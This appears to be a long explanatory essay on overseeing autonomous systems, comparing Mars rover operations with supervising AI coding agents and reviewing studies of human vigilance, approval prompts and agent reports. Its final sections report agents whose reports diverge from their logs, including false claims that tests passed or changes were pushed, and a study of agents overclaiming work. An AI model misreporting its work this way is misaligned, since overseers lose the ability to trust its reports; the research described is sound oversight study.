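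The rover can also change its own schedule. For more than two years after landing, it carried out activities at times that people had fixed in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that an onboard planner took over on 5 October 2023. The planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take, which has greatly reduced the rover's idle time. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. But the operators can no longer know exactly when each activity will happen, so they have to consider more possible outcomes when they plan.

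### Five kilometres in a month

In March 2022 the Perseverance team wanted to reach an ancient river delta quickly. Over the next 31 sols, during the Rapid Traverse Campaign, the rover drove 5,063.4 metres, more than in the previous 13 months. AutoNav planned 94.8% of that distance.

Much of the preparation happened weeks earlier, when the planners chose the route. The direct route was 2.4 kilometres long but crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected AutoNav to make slow progress. They chose a 4.8-kilometre route around the edge, over ground similar to what AutoNav had already handled well. This made it safer to check less often, because the rover was less likely to meet anything its limits did not cover.

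Rankin and colleagues describe several changes to the team's checks and procedures. The rover has to stop for most communication sessions, so the team often cancelled the midday ones to gain driving time. People had scheduled most corrections to the rover's estimate of its heading by hand, but now the rover could detect when it needed a correction and make one using the Sun. The team updated the software that validates commands so that it could handle drives lasting several sols. The team also retrieved one image pair in seven instead of one in five, because the rover was running out of storage.

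In the boldest change, the team planned a drive without knowing where the last one had ended. At some times in the mission, data from Mars arrive too late for the day shift on Earth, and the team would normally lose a sol of driving each time. Instead, the team resent the previous commands with extra waypoints at the end. The rover had stored which leg it was on, so it skipped the legs it had finished and continued from there.

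| Sol | What the team knew when it planned the drive | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| 407 | Where the rover was, as usual | 209 m |
| 408 | Nothing about the drive on sol 407 | 274 m |
| 409 | The result of sol 407, but not of sol 408 | 217 m |

The three drives added up to 699.9 metres, a record for driving without people confirming the rover's position along the way. The plan had to work wherever the rover was, including far off the route if it had gone around an obstacle. For the last drive, the analyst could assess only the drive from two sols earlier and judge whether anything in it might affect the next one. A fault on sol 408 would have blocked the drive on sol 409 in any case, so a wrong guess would probably have caused a delay rather than the loss of the rover.

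Early in the campaign, modelling the drives produced so much data that a planning tool on Earth exceeded a file-size limit, and the team did not send that sol's drive. The team got the tool working again by no longer modelling every drive command, which made the check slightly less complete.

On sol 390, the first of a three-sol weekend plan, an unknown software bug reset the rover's computer in the middle of a drive. The reset left the rover standing still in a safe mode, which kept it unharmed but cancelled the next two drives. The team spent another sol on recovery and one more taking the images it needed to plan again. The rover averaged about 210 metres per driving sol during the campaign, so it lost up to 840 metres of progress over the four sols without driving.

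### How the rover loses its place

Mars has no satellite navigation, so Perseverance works out how far it has moved by comparing features in successive camera images, a method called visual odometry. Each comparison has a small error, and the errors add up. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) says that on long drives the rover's estimate of its position can be off by up to 35 metres.

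This matters because the planners draw keep-out zones on a map made from orbit. A rover that doesn't know exactly where it is doesn't know exactly where the zones are either. The software keeps an estimate of its own uncertainty and enlarges the zones to match. If the gap between two zones is w metres wide and the position could be wrong by u metres in any direction, the width the rover can still use is

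usable width = w − 2u

In a hypothetical example, a 30-metre gap shrinks to 10 metres when the uncertainty reaches 10 metres and closes when it reaches 15, although the ground has not changed.

This happened on sol 385, during the Rapid Traverse Campaign. The route went between two craters that the planners had marked as forbidden. After about 470 metres of driving over three sols, the rover's position was so uncertain that no path was certain to avoid both zones, and the rover stopped, as the planners had expected. They used new images to locate the rover, which reset the uncertainty, and it then drove through the gap safely.

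People used to work out the rover's position after every drive by matching a panorama from the rover to pictures taken from orbit, which could take a day or more. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to do this alone in about two minutes, to within about 25 centimetres. JPL first tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time. The method runs on an ordinary commercial processor, which is less reliable on Mars, so the rover repeats the calculation several times and one of its main computers checks that the answers agree.

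AI agents also drift on long tasks, as one doubtful assumption leads to another, but their software generally has no comparable estimate of how far the work may have strayed from what the user wanted. A cap on the number of actions is a crude substitute, because it stops an agent after the same amount of work whether the agent is far off track or nearly finished.

### Fifty metres of turning wheels

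A stop condition helps only if the machine measures what is going wrong. On 26 April 2005, the team operating Opportunity, an earlier NASA rover, planned a drive of about 90 metres. According to a status report carried by Mars Daily, the rover dug into soft sand after about 40 metres while trying to climb a dune 30 centimetres tall.

It did not stop there. Slides from JPL (2009) record that 50 metres of "blind" driving produced only 2 metres of progress and buried the wheels. Engineers measure slip as the share of the commanded distance that the rover fails to cover, which here was

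slip = 1 − 2/50 = 96%

In blind driving, the rover calculates its position from how far its wheels have turned, without checking the cameras. The drive would have looked almost normal by that measure. Images sent afterwards showed all four corner wheels sunk by more than half their height.

The team used a rover on Earth to test ways of freeing Opportunity before trying them on Mars. JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) says the escape took more than five weeks of planning, testing and careful driving. JPL also reports that in eight of the escape drives, Opportunity advanced 26 centimetres while its wheels turned far enough to cover 46 metres.

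Opportunity already had visual odometry, which measures how far a rover has actually moved. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies explain in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that this lets a rover detect slip that nobody foresaw. After the accident, the team added a "slip check" to Opportunity's drives. According to Mars and Me (2010), a blog by one of the rover's drivers, the rover tries to drive a short distance, and the check blocks further driving if the rover falls too far short.

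The team was using a strict slip limit of 30% by June 2005. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, Opportunity tried to move 25 centimetres but managed 17.1, a slip of 32%, so it did not make the second move in the plan. A slip check stopped the rover again in October. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that the team had planned a 45-metre drive, but slip reached 44.5% in the first 5 metres, above a limit of 40%. Two sols later, the rover drove back to firmer ground.

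Slip checks did not prevent every such accident. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* describes a later one in which Opportunity's rear wheels dug in before the rover detected that it wasn't making progress and ended the drive. The mission's lead scientist thought it was "not as bad" as the first. The check could also cause problems. Mars and Me describes a drive that had already stopped because its time was up. The slip check then ran, detected no movement, and set off an error that the end-of-day cleanup commands did not clear.

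The original failure was a silent error because the rover measured effort rather than results, much as "Cleaned up 14 old branches" counts deletions. The failure also supports the main objection to limits, since the rover could detect slip but got stuck because nobody had instructed it to check for slip on that drive.

### Stating what a plan is for

Operators could give a rover more freedom if they could tell it what they wanted and let it work out the details. Chan and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on Perseverance or its predecessor Curiosity to find out how operators explain their intentions to each other. They found that operators had great difficulty stating what a plan was for.

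Scientists begin planning with rough ideas of what they might observe and how much power and time will be available. Their aims become precise only as new data arrive and colleagues compare possible plans. Chan and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption in automated planning research that people can state their intent perfectly before the work begins. They expect stating intent to get harder as rovers make more decisions, because operators will know less about the rover's condition while it works and will have to say in advance what they would want in many different situations.

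The missions rely on staff who spend much of their time explaining the scientists' aims to engineers and the engineers' constraints to scientists. Several of these jobs were created months after operations had started. One interviewee said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication". About 40% of the quotations the study classified concerned this kind of communication, but seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating jobs, so the figure may exaggerate how much of the missions' work it takes up.

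The study did not measure how often a misunderstood aim led to a bad plan, but it suggests that vague requests are not always careless. If experts with a shared mission need hours of discussion to decide what they want from a single day, someone who types "clean up old branches" may not have decided what counts as old. A preview would at least give them something concrete to react to.

### The drives that Claude planned

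JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that JPL let Anthropic's Claude models do part of the planners' job, choosing the waypoints for drives of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied images from orbit, built a route out of ten-metre segments, and then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the special language the rovers use.

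Before sending any commands, the engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. This can show whether the rover's software will accept the commands and where the rover should end up. But the number of variables is a poor measure of how thorough the check was, because the simulation depends on the same kind of terrain model as the plan and can still be wrong about the sand.

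The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. At one narrow corridor, they divided the route more finely than Claude had, because pictures taken from the ground gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. Claude had not seen those pictures. (According to JPL, the AI used the same images and data as human planners, but this seems to be true only of the orbital data.) The correction therefore came from the engineers' better information rather than from rereading Claude's work.

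The rover then drove both routes with its usual protections, so AutoNav could have gone around a boulder or stopped if a waypoint had led towards one. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude makes a serious planning mistake, and the reports do not cover what would have happened without the engineers' changes. But the AI-written plans did go through three separate checks: simulation, expert review and limits on the rover itself. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time, and much of the remaining work will presumably be checking.

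### How far the comparison holds

Rover teams show that people can supervise a machine they hear from once a day, or occasionally less often, but most users of AI agents lack nearly everything that makes this work.

The first thing users of AI agents lack is good telemetry, the measurements a machine sends back. The engineers who designed Perseverance's telemetry are not the ones who plan its day, and the software that chooses its route does not write the report on the drive. An agent's user, by contrast, usually reads the agent's own report. Few users have a short list of things to check in the log, or software that shows them signs of trouble first.

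Rover teams can also rehearse in simulations and with a full-scale test rover, and the ground on Mars changes little from one day to the next. A developer can often test an agent's changes on a copy of a program, but many of an agent's other actions cannot be usefully rehearsed.

The robotics team had about 50 members in 2022, most of whom also had other duties. Chan and colleagues note that operators train for months and shadow experienced colleagues before they take part. They have hours to study the data and a strong reason to be careful, since nobody can go to Mars to free a stuck rover. In 2009, Opportunity's twin, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. The user of an agent, however, may be one person reading a paragraph between meetings, who for most tasks could not justify anything like a rover team's effort.

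Stopping is also safer for a rover than for some agents. When the computer reset on sol 390, the rover stood still and lost only time. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable. Stopping to wait for a person works as a default only if someone has designed the task to pause safely between steps.

In other ways, an agent is easier to supervise than a rover. Its full log is available immediately, whereas a rover team must choose which pictures to retrieve. The user can interrupt it within seconds, give it new instructions ten times an hour, and restore an earlier version of a file when it makes a mistake. A user who hears from an agent only once a day has usually chosen that schedule or is busy. Perseverance's team also chose less contact when it cancelled communication sessions so the rover could drive farther, but the team had studied the route for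 weeks and the rover would stop by itself.

The slip check is probably the easiest practice to copy, because it needs no large team. It compares what the machine was supposed to achieve with a separate measurement of what happened, early enough that there is little to repair. For the branch request, the harness could count the branches on the shared server after the first deletion. If the user had meant only local branches, that count should not change, so a drop would stop the agent before it deleted the other 13.

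## Do people keep judging when they are asked often or watch for long?

A rover analyst reviews one batch of data a day and works from a fixed list of questions. An agent's user may instead answer prompts all afternoon, or half-watch a window while the agent works. Either way, the user's judgment has to be as good at the fortieth action, or in the fortieth minute, as it was at the start. Decades before AI agents existed, psychologists were testing this kind of endurance in people who watched instruments.

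### Watching something that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not automate. That usually means noticing that the automation has failed and taking over.

Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants traditionally made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive. But Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

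An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. At manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Similarly, a user who gets a permission prompt 40 minutes into a run may understand the command but not the reason for it, which depends on what the agent did earlier.

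Another of Bainbridge's ironies is harder to fix through design. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more into account, the operator cannot confirm in real time that its decisions are right, only that the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". For AI agents it is only partly impossible, because a user who cannot check the code still knows what they asked for.

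Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew did not realise anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Similarly, when an agent's command fails, it tries another. This is normally what the user wants, but someone watching steady progress may not realise that the last three steps were workarounds. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

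### Out of the loop

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from failed automation the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people. After the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

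Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the branch example, a user might perceive that the agent has listed 14 branches, understand that the branches are on the shared server, and anticipate that the agent is about to delete them. Someone who has been half-watching may perceive the list without understanding where the branches are or anticipating the deletion.

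Kaber and Endsley ran a larger comparison with 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which divided four jobs between student and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out.

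The students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked questions to measure situation awareness.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) report, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, that while the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies together. But when the automation failed, they recovered less well if it had been carrying out the decisions for them, as an AI agent does.

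Three failures in ten minutes gave these students more reason to stay alert than most supervisors have, since real automation may run for weeks without a fault. But a user rarely has to take over from an agent within seconds. They can stop it and spend an hour reading the log, so slow recovery matters less for them than failing to notice the problem.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

A controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026 directly tested whether people notice dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic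 then measured how many of the same commands its automatic check, auto mode, would block.

Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
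|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having testers back up auto mode would have blocked six more commands, 943 instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Testers were also less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed, catching only 5% of those compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

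Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains at most a small part of the misses, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. If they had stayed at 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Some of the decline may not be due to fatigue either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click through prompts fastest reach the fiftieth soonest.

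The testers might have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. A developer whose own customer database was at stake would probably look harder at a command that mentioned it, but this study doesn't show how much harder.

The study also could not test the effect of the user's own knowledge of the task, because spotting a clearly dangerous command requires only reading the prompt. An owner who reads the prompt might do much better than a hired tester on an error like the branch deletion, but an owner who doesn't read it will miss both that kind of error and the clearly dangerous commands.

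Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the average catch rate doesn't show whether some people are consistently better at catching them. Perhaps one person in seven reads everything and catches nearly every dangerous command, or perhaps everyone catches about one in seven. A company could look for its careful readers and give them the important approvals if the first explanation is right, but choosing different people wouldn't help if the second is. Researchers could distinguish between the two by giving each person several dangerous prompts.

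A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that refused every command would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this study.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote the next day that he accepted the main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. He also pointed out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

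Anthropic has some similar evidence from real work. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects with real owners, so one objection to the experiment does not apply. But users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

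### What people do as they gain experience

Outside experiments, people change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users behaved as they completed more sessions. It measured interruptions per "turn", the period from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
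|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* repeats this interpretation, in which users shift their attention to where it is useful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". On that view, they have given up many approvals and added very little other oversight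 in their place.

The reasons for interrupting give some support to both. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or correct something in only about 3% of their turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt). That is still supervision, but less than the 9% figure suggests.

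The length of a turn also affects whether a user can monitor it. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch in full. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and watching one that long from start to finish would exceed Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Active monitoring is therefore plausible for ordinary turns but much less so for the longest ones, in which the agent has the most time to go wrong.

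Data from other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models show a similar gap. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to withdraw from the work that is hardest to check afterwards. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

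Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the style of supervision. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the growth in automatic approval may be people changing a setting they disliked. Many new users have started in auto mode since August 2026, so the 20% figure now describes an older product. People who distrust the agent also probably give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain are more trusting.

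Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This fits the favourable reading, but a better model would produce the same pattern even if its users were paying no attention. Choosing between the readings would require knowing how many errors users let pass, which a count of interventions doesn't measure.

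The agent can also stop to ask for human input. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval before acting (11%).

People can handle questions like these better than constant prompts, because the questions come when there is something to decide and nobody has to stay vigilant in between. But this depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The agent that deleted the branches did not identify anything to ask about. Gulati and colleagues found that models often failed to ask even when a task lacked essential information.

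### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The lapses described so far might go away after a night's sleep. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise agents, the more they lose the skills that supervision needs.

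They first argue that current agents require users to pursue their own goals while also approving actions, checking results and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are routine, so people come to answer them by habit and do not easily switch to deliberate thought when an unusual one appears. Users also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they get less practice at recognising when it is wrong.

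Bainbridge foresaw the same problem in industry. An operator's knowledge of a plant develops through use, and she worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, an experience their successors would never have. Most people who now supervise coding agents learned to program without them, so any loss of skill may not become obvious until a later generation takes over the supervision.

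There is less evidence of lasting damage than of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss, a review of how students who over-rely on AI think less critically, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. None of these measures whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer errors than they did at the start. Interviews with experienced developers come closer. Some felt distant from the code they had to review and had trouble fixing even simple problems in it. They may have lost skill, or they may have been unfamiliar with code they hadn't written.

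Reviewers who miss errors because they are tired need breaks or fewer prompts, but these won't help reviewers who no longer know how the work is done. Anthropic's experiment cannot distinguish between these causes because it covered only one session per tester.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired users could make agents worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired user may approve any plan that reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and do not show it happening in a particular product.

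They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts on the user's authority, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do adapt in some way, but don't show whether they supervise better or supervise less.

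Mitchell and colleagues conclude that somebody has to assess the agent's actions during the run. They do not think people can avoid the problem by reviewing only the finished output, because some harmful actions cannot be undone by then and AI systems make errors in patterns that output review does not reliably detect. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

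This creates a difficulty for them because people are bad at assessing a long run as it happens. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, adds timely intervention to the knowledge and control that Sterz and colleagues require. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for making all three possible. Otherwise, a user who is told to "stay in the loop" is responsible for oversight without having the means to carry it out.

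### Remedies, and how much is known about them

Mitchell and colleagues group their proposals into six kinds. The examples below are theirs, with the branches added to one of them.

| Kind of remedy | Example | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records which branches should go before seeing the agent's choice | Users may dislike it |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Some changes may already be irreversible |
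| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants a known error to see whether the reviewer catches it | It is a form of surveillance |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | It takes time away from other work |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | A lone user has nobody to rotate with |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | An agent's user usually does gain |

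They drew these from research on automation and on how people use computers, and have not tested them together on people supervising agents. The evidence for them varies. For friction, they cite evidence that making people think before they see a recommendation reduces overreliance, but also that people may prefer systems without it. A company that sells agents therefore has a reason to leave it out.

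Rotation has older and more direct support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that people monitoring an automated task in a flight simulation detected more of its failures after briefly doing the task by hand. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. A developer could, for example, make one change in ten without the agent, though nobody has established how much practice would be enough.

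Software could start measuring reviewers' attention now. If a reviewer approves actions faster and faster while the approval rate stays the same, or approves a long script in one second, they have probably stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers might use such records to judge staff, and that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a reviewer who knows about the timer can wait ten seconds before clicking. They also propose two new measures, which track whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires.

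Planted errors test whether the person catches mistakes, which matters most, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one experiment she describes, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted errors might avoid this loss of trust if the software revealed each one as a test immediately after the person answered. A reviewer would need to see quite a few, because someone who catches half of all planted errors still has a one-in-eight chance of missing three in a row.

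Automatic checks avoid the attention problem for the errors they cover. Auto mode's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend machine verification for anything that needs no judgement. The problems left for the person are then rarer and harder, as Bainbridge described. If the check stops nearly every obviously dangerous command, a user may see a real problem once in several months and have no recent practice in recognising one.

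Extending Bainbridge's idea to remedies, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training, procedures and design can also increase the problems they are supposed to reduce. Bainbridge gave an early example of plants that trained operators to follow written instructions, then relied on them to use their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation. A compulsory checklist for approving an agent's actions could also weaken oversight if people learn to fill it in without looking at the action.

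Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice in their ordinary work. Few managers would think to spend more on training reviewers when the agent rarely makes mistakes.

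## Do the agent's plan and report match what it did?

Someone who has stopped watching an agent depends on its plan and its report. The agent writes both but not the log, so researchers can check them against the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) does this for 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' own recorded work with agents, and 83% of the sessions are from Claude Code.

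### Comparing a plan, a log and a report

A sentence is hard to compare directly with a command, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of actions of six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising tasks, and anything else. They sorted the log with fixed rules but needed a language model to pick out the steps in the plans and the claims in the reports.

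Call the three sequences P (plan), L (log) and R (report), and let |P| be the number of steps in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

It is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out, with each claim matching at most one action:

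omission = 1 − (actions in L that a claim matches) / |L|

Repair compares the report with both of the other records:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work, so it understates how far the agent departed from the plan. The idea comes from Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people use plans as loose guides and make their work look planned when they describe it afterwards.

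Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a program and run its tests, so P is read, write, execute. It never runs the tests, and its log L is read, read, write, read, write. P and L share the sequence read, write, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The agent reports that it "updated the program and ran the tests", so R is write, execute. Only the first claim matches a logged action, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Both claims match the plan but only one matches the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

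### How much the reports leave out

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions would omit 55 of them, or 93%, if each claim matched a different action. Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of actions.

Matching each claim to only one action raises this figure. Any reader would take "updated all seven buttons" to cover seven edits, but it counts as covering one. With four claims and 59 actions, omission cannot fall below 93% however good the report is, so the average mainly reflects how short the reports are.

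Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The lists had an average F1 score of 0.20 against the real logs, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were real with the share of real actions that were listed. A completely accurate list of four actions from a log of 59 would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.14, so this result, too, mostly reflects length.

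According to the paper's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. But the body of the paper reports a small difference for omission, which was 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's lines. That is about one more omitted action in a session of 59.

### When the agent leaves its plan

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps. Some of this is reasonable, since an agent may find a planned step unnecessary after reading the code.

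Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, and the median repair value was zero. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log (a correlation of 0.55). The pattern held after Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the length of all three records, though part of it may still come from how they built the measures, because a log that contains little except reading will share few steps with any plan or report, which raises both divergence and repair. They don't claim that agents mean to hide anything, and their data cannot show the cause.

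If the pattern is real, it is a problem for users who approve plans. They already expect the agent to take the planned steps, and a report that is biased towards the plan will confirm that expectation even in sessions where the log would not.

Departing from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed the agent's work. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35. Later changes are an imperfect sign of error, because developers can miss mistakes or rewrite good code to suit their taste. Still, the result suggests that if software interrupted the user at every departure, many of the interruptions would have little to do with the quality of the work.

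The result is weaker evidence against previews themselves, because the study did not separate plans that a user had approved from notes that an agent wrote as it worked. The measure also ignores what an action affects. Deleting branches on the server instead of on a laptop leaves the sequence of action types unchanged, so the deletion could count as following the plan perfectly. A preview can catch that kind of error if it specifies where the action will happen.

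The agent may also not follow its early plan. In 535 sessions, the agent wrote both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose, and the two overlapped little (average F1 of 0.28). The task lists usually came early and reflected the user's request, while the prose plans came later and reflected the code.

### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked how many claims the logs supported. They used simple rules to settle many of the claims that named a file or a command, and a language model to judge the rest, about half of the total. To test the model, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of the 99 as supported, but they accepted only 36. They rejected 37 of the 66 that the model had accepted.

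Agreement between the two was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's estimate of 35.3%.

The main results still hold. The omission results rely partly on the same model, but a lenient model would match too many claims to actions and make the reports look more complete than they were. The recoverability results don't use the model's verdicts. The divergence and repair results depend on extracting the steps in a plan, and that extraction passed a separate hand check. In that check, 81% of the extracted steps were in the text, and 41 of 50 passages had no step missing.

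The hand check also found false reports, which are worse than brief ones because a report can leave out 93% of the actions and still be accurate. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the server when the log showed only file edits and a status check.

### Claiming to have read everything

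*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents claim work they did not do. The researchers gave agents running on 12 AI models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job involved 100 to 519 files and had one to four planted defects. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

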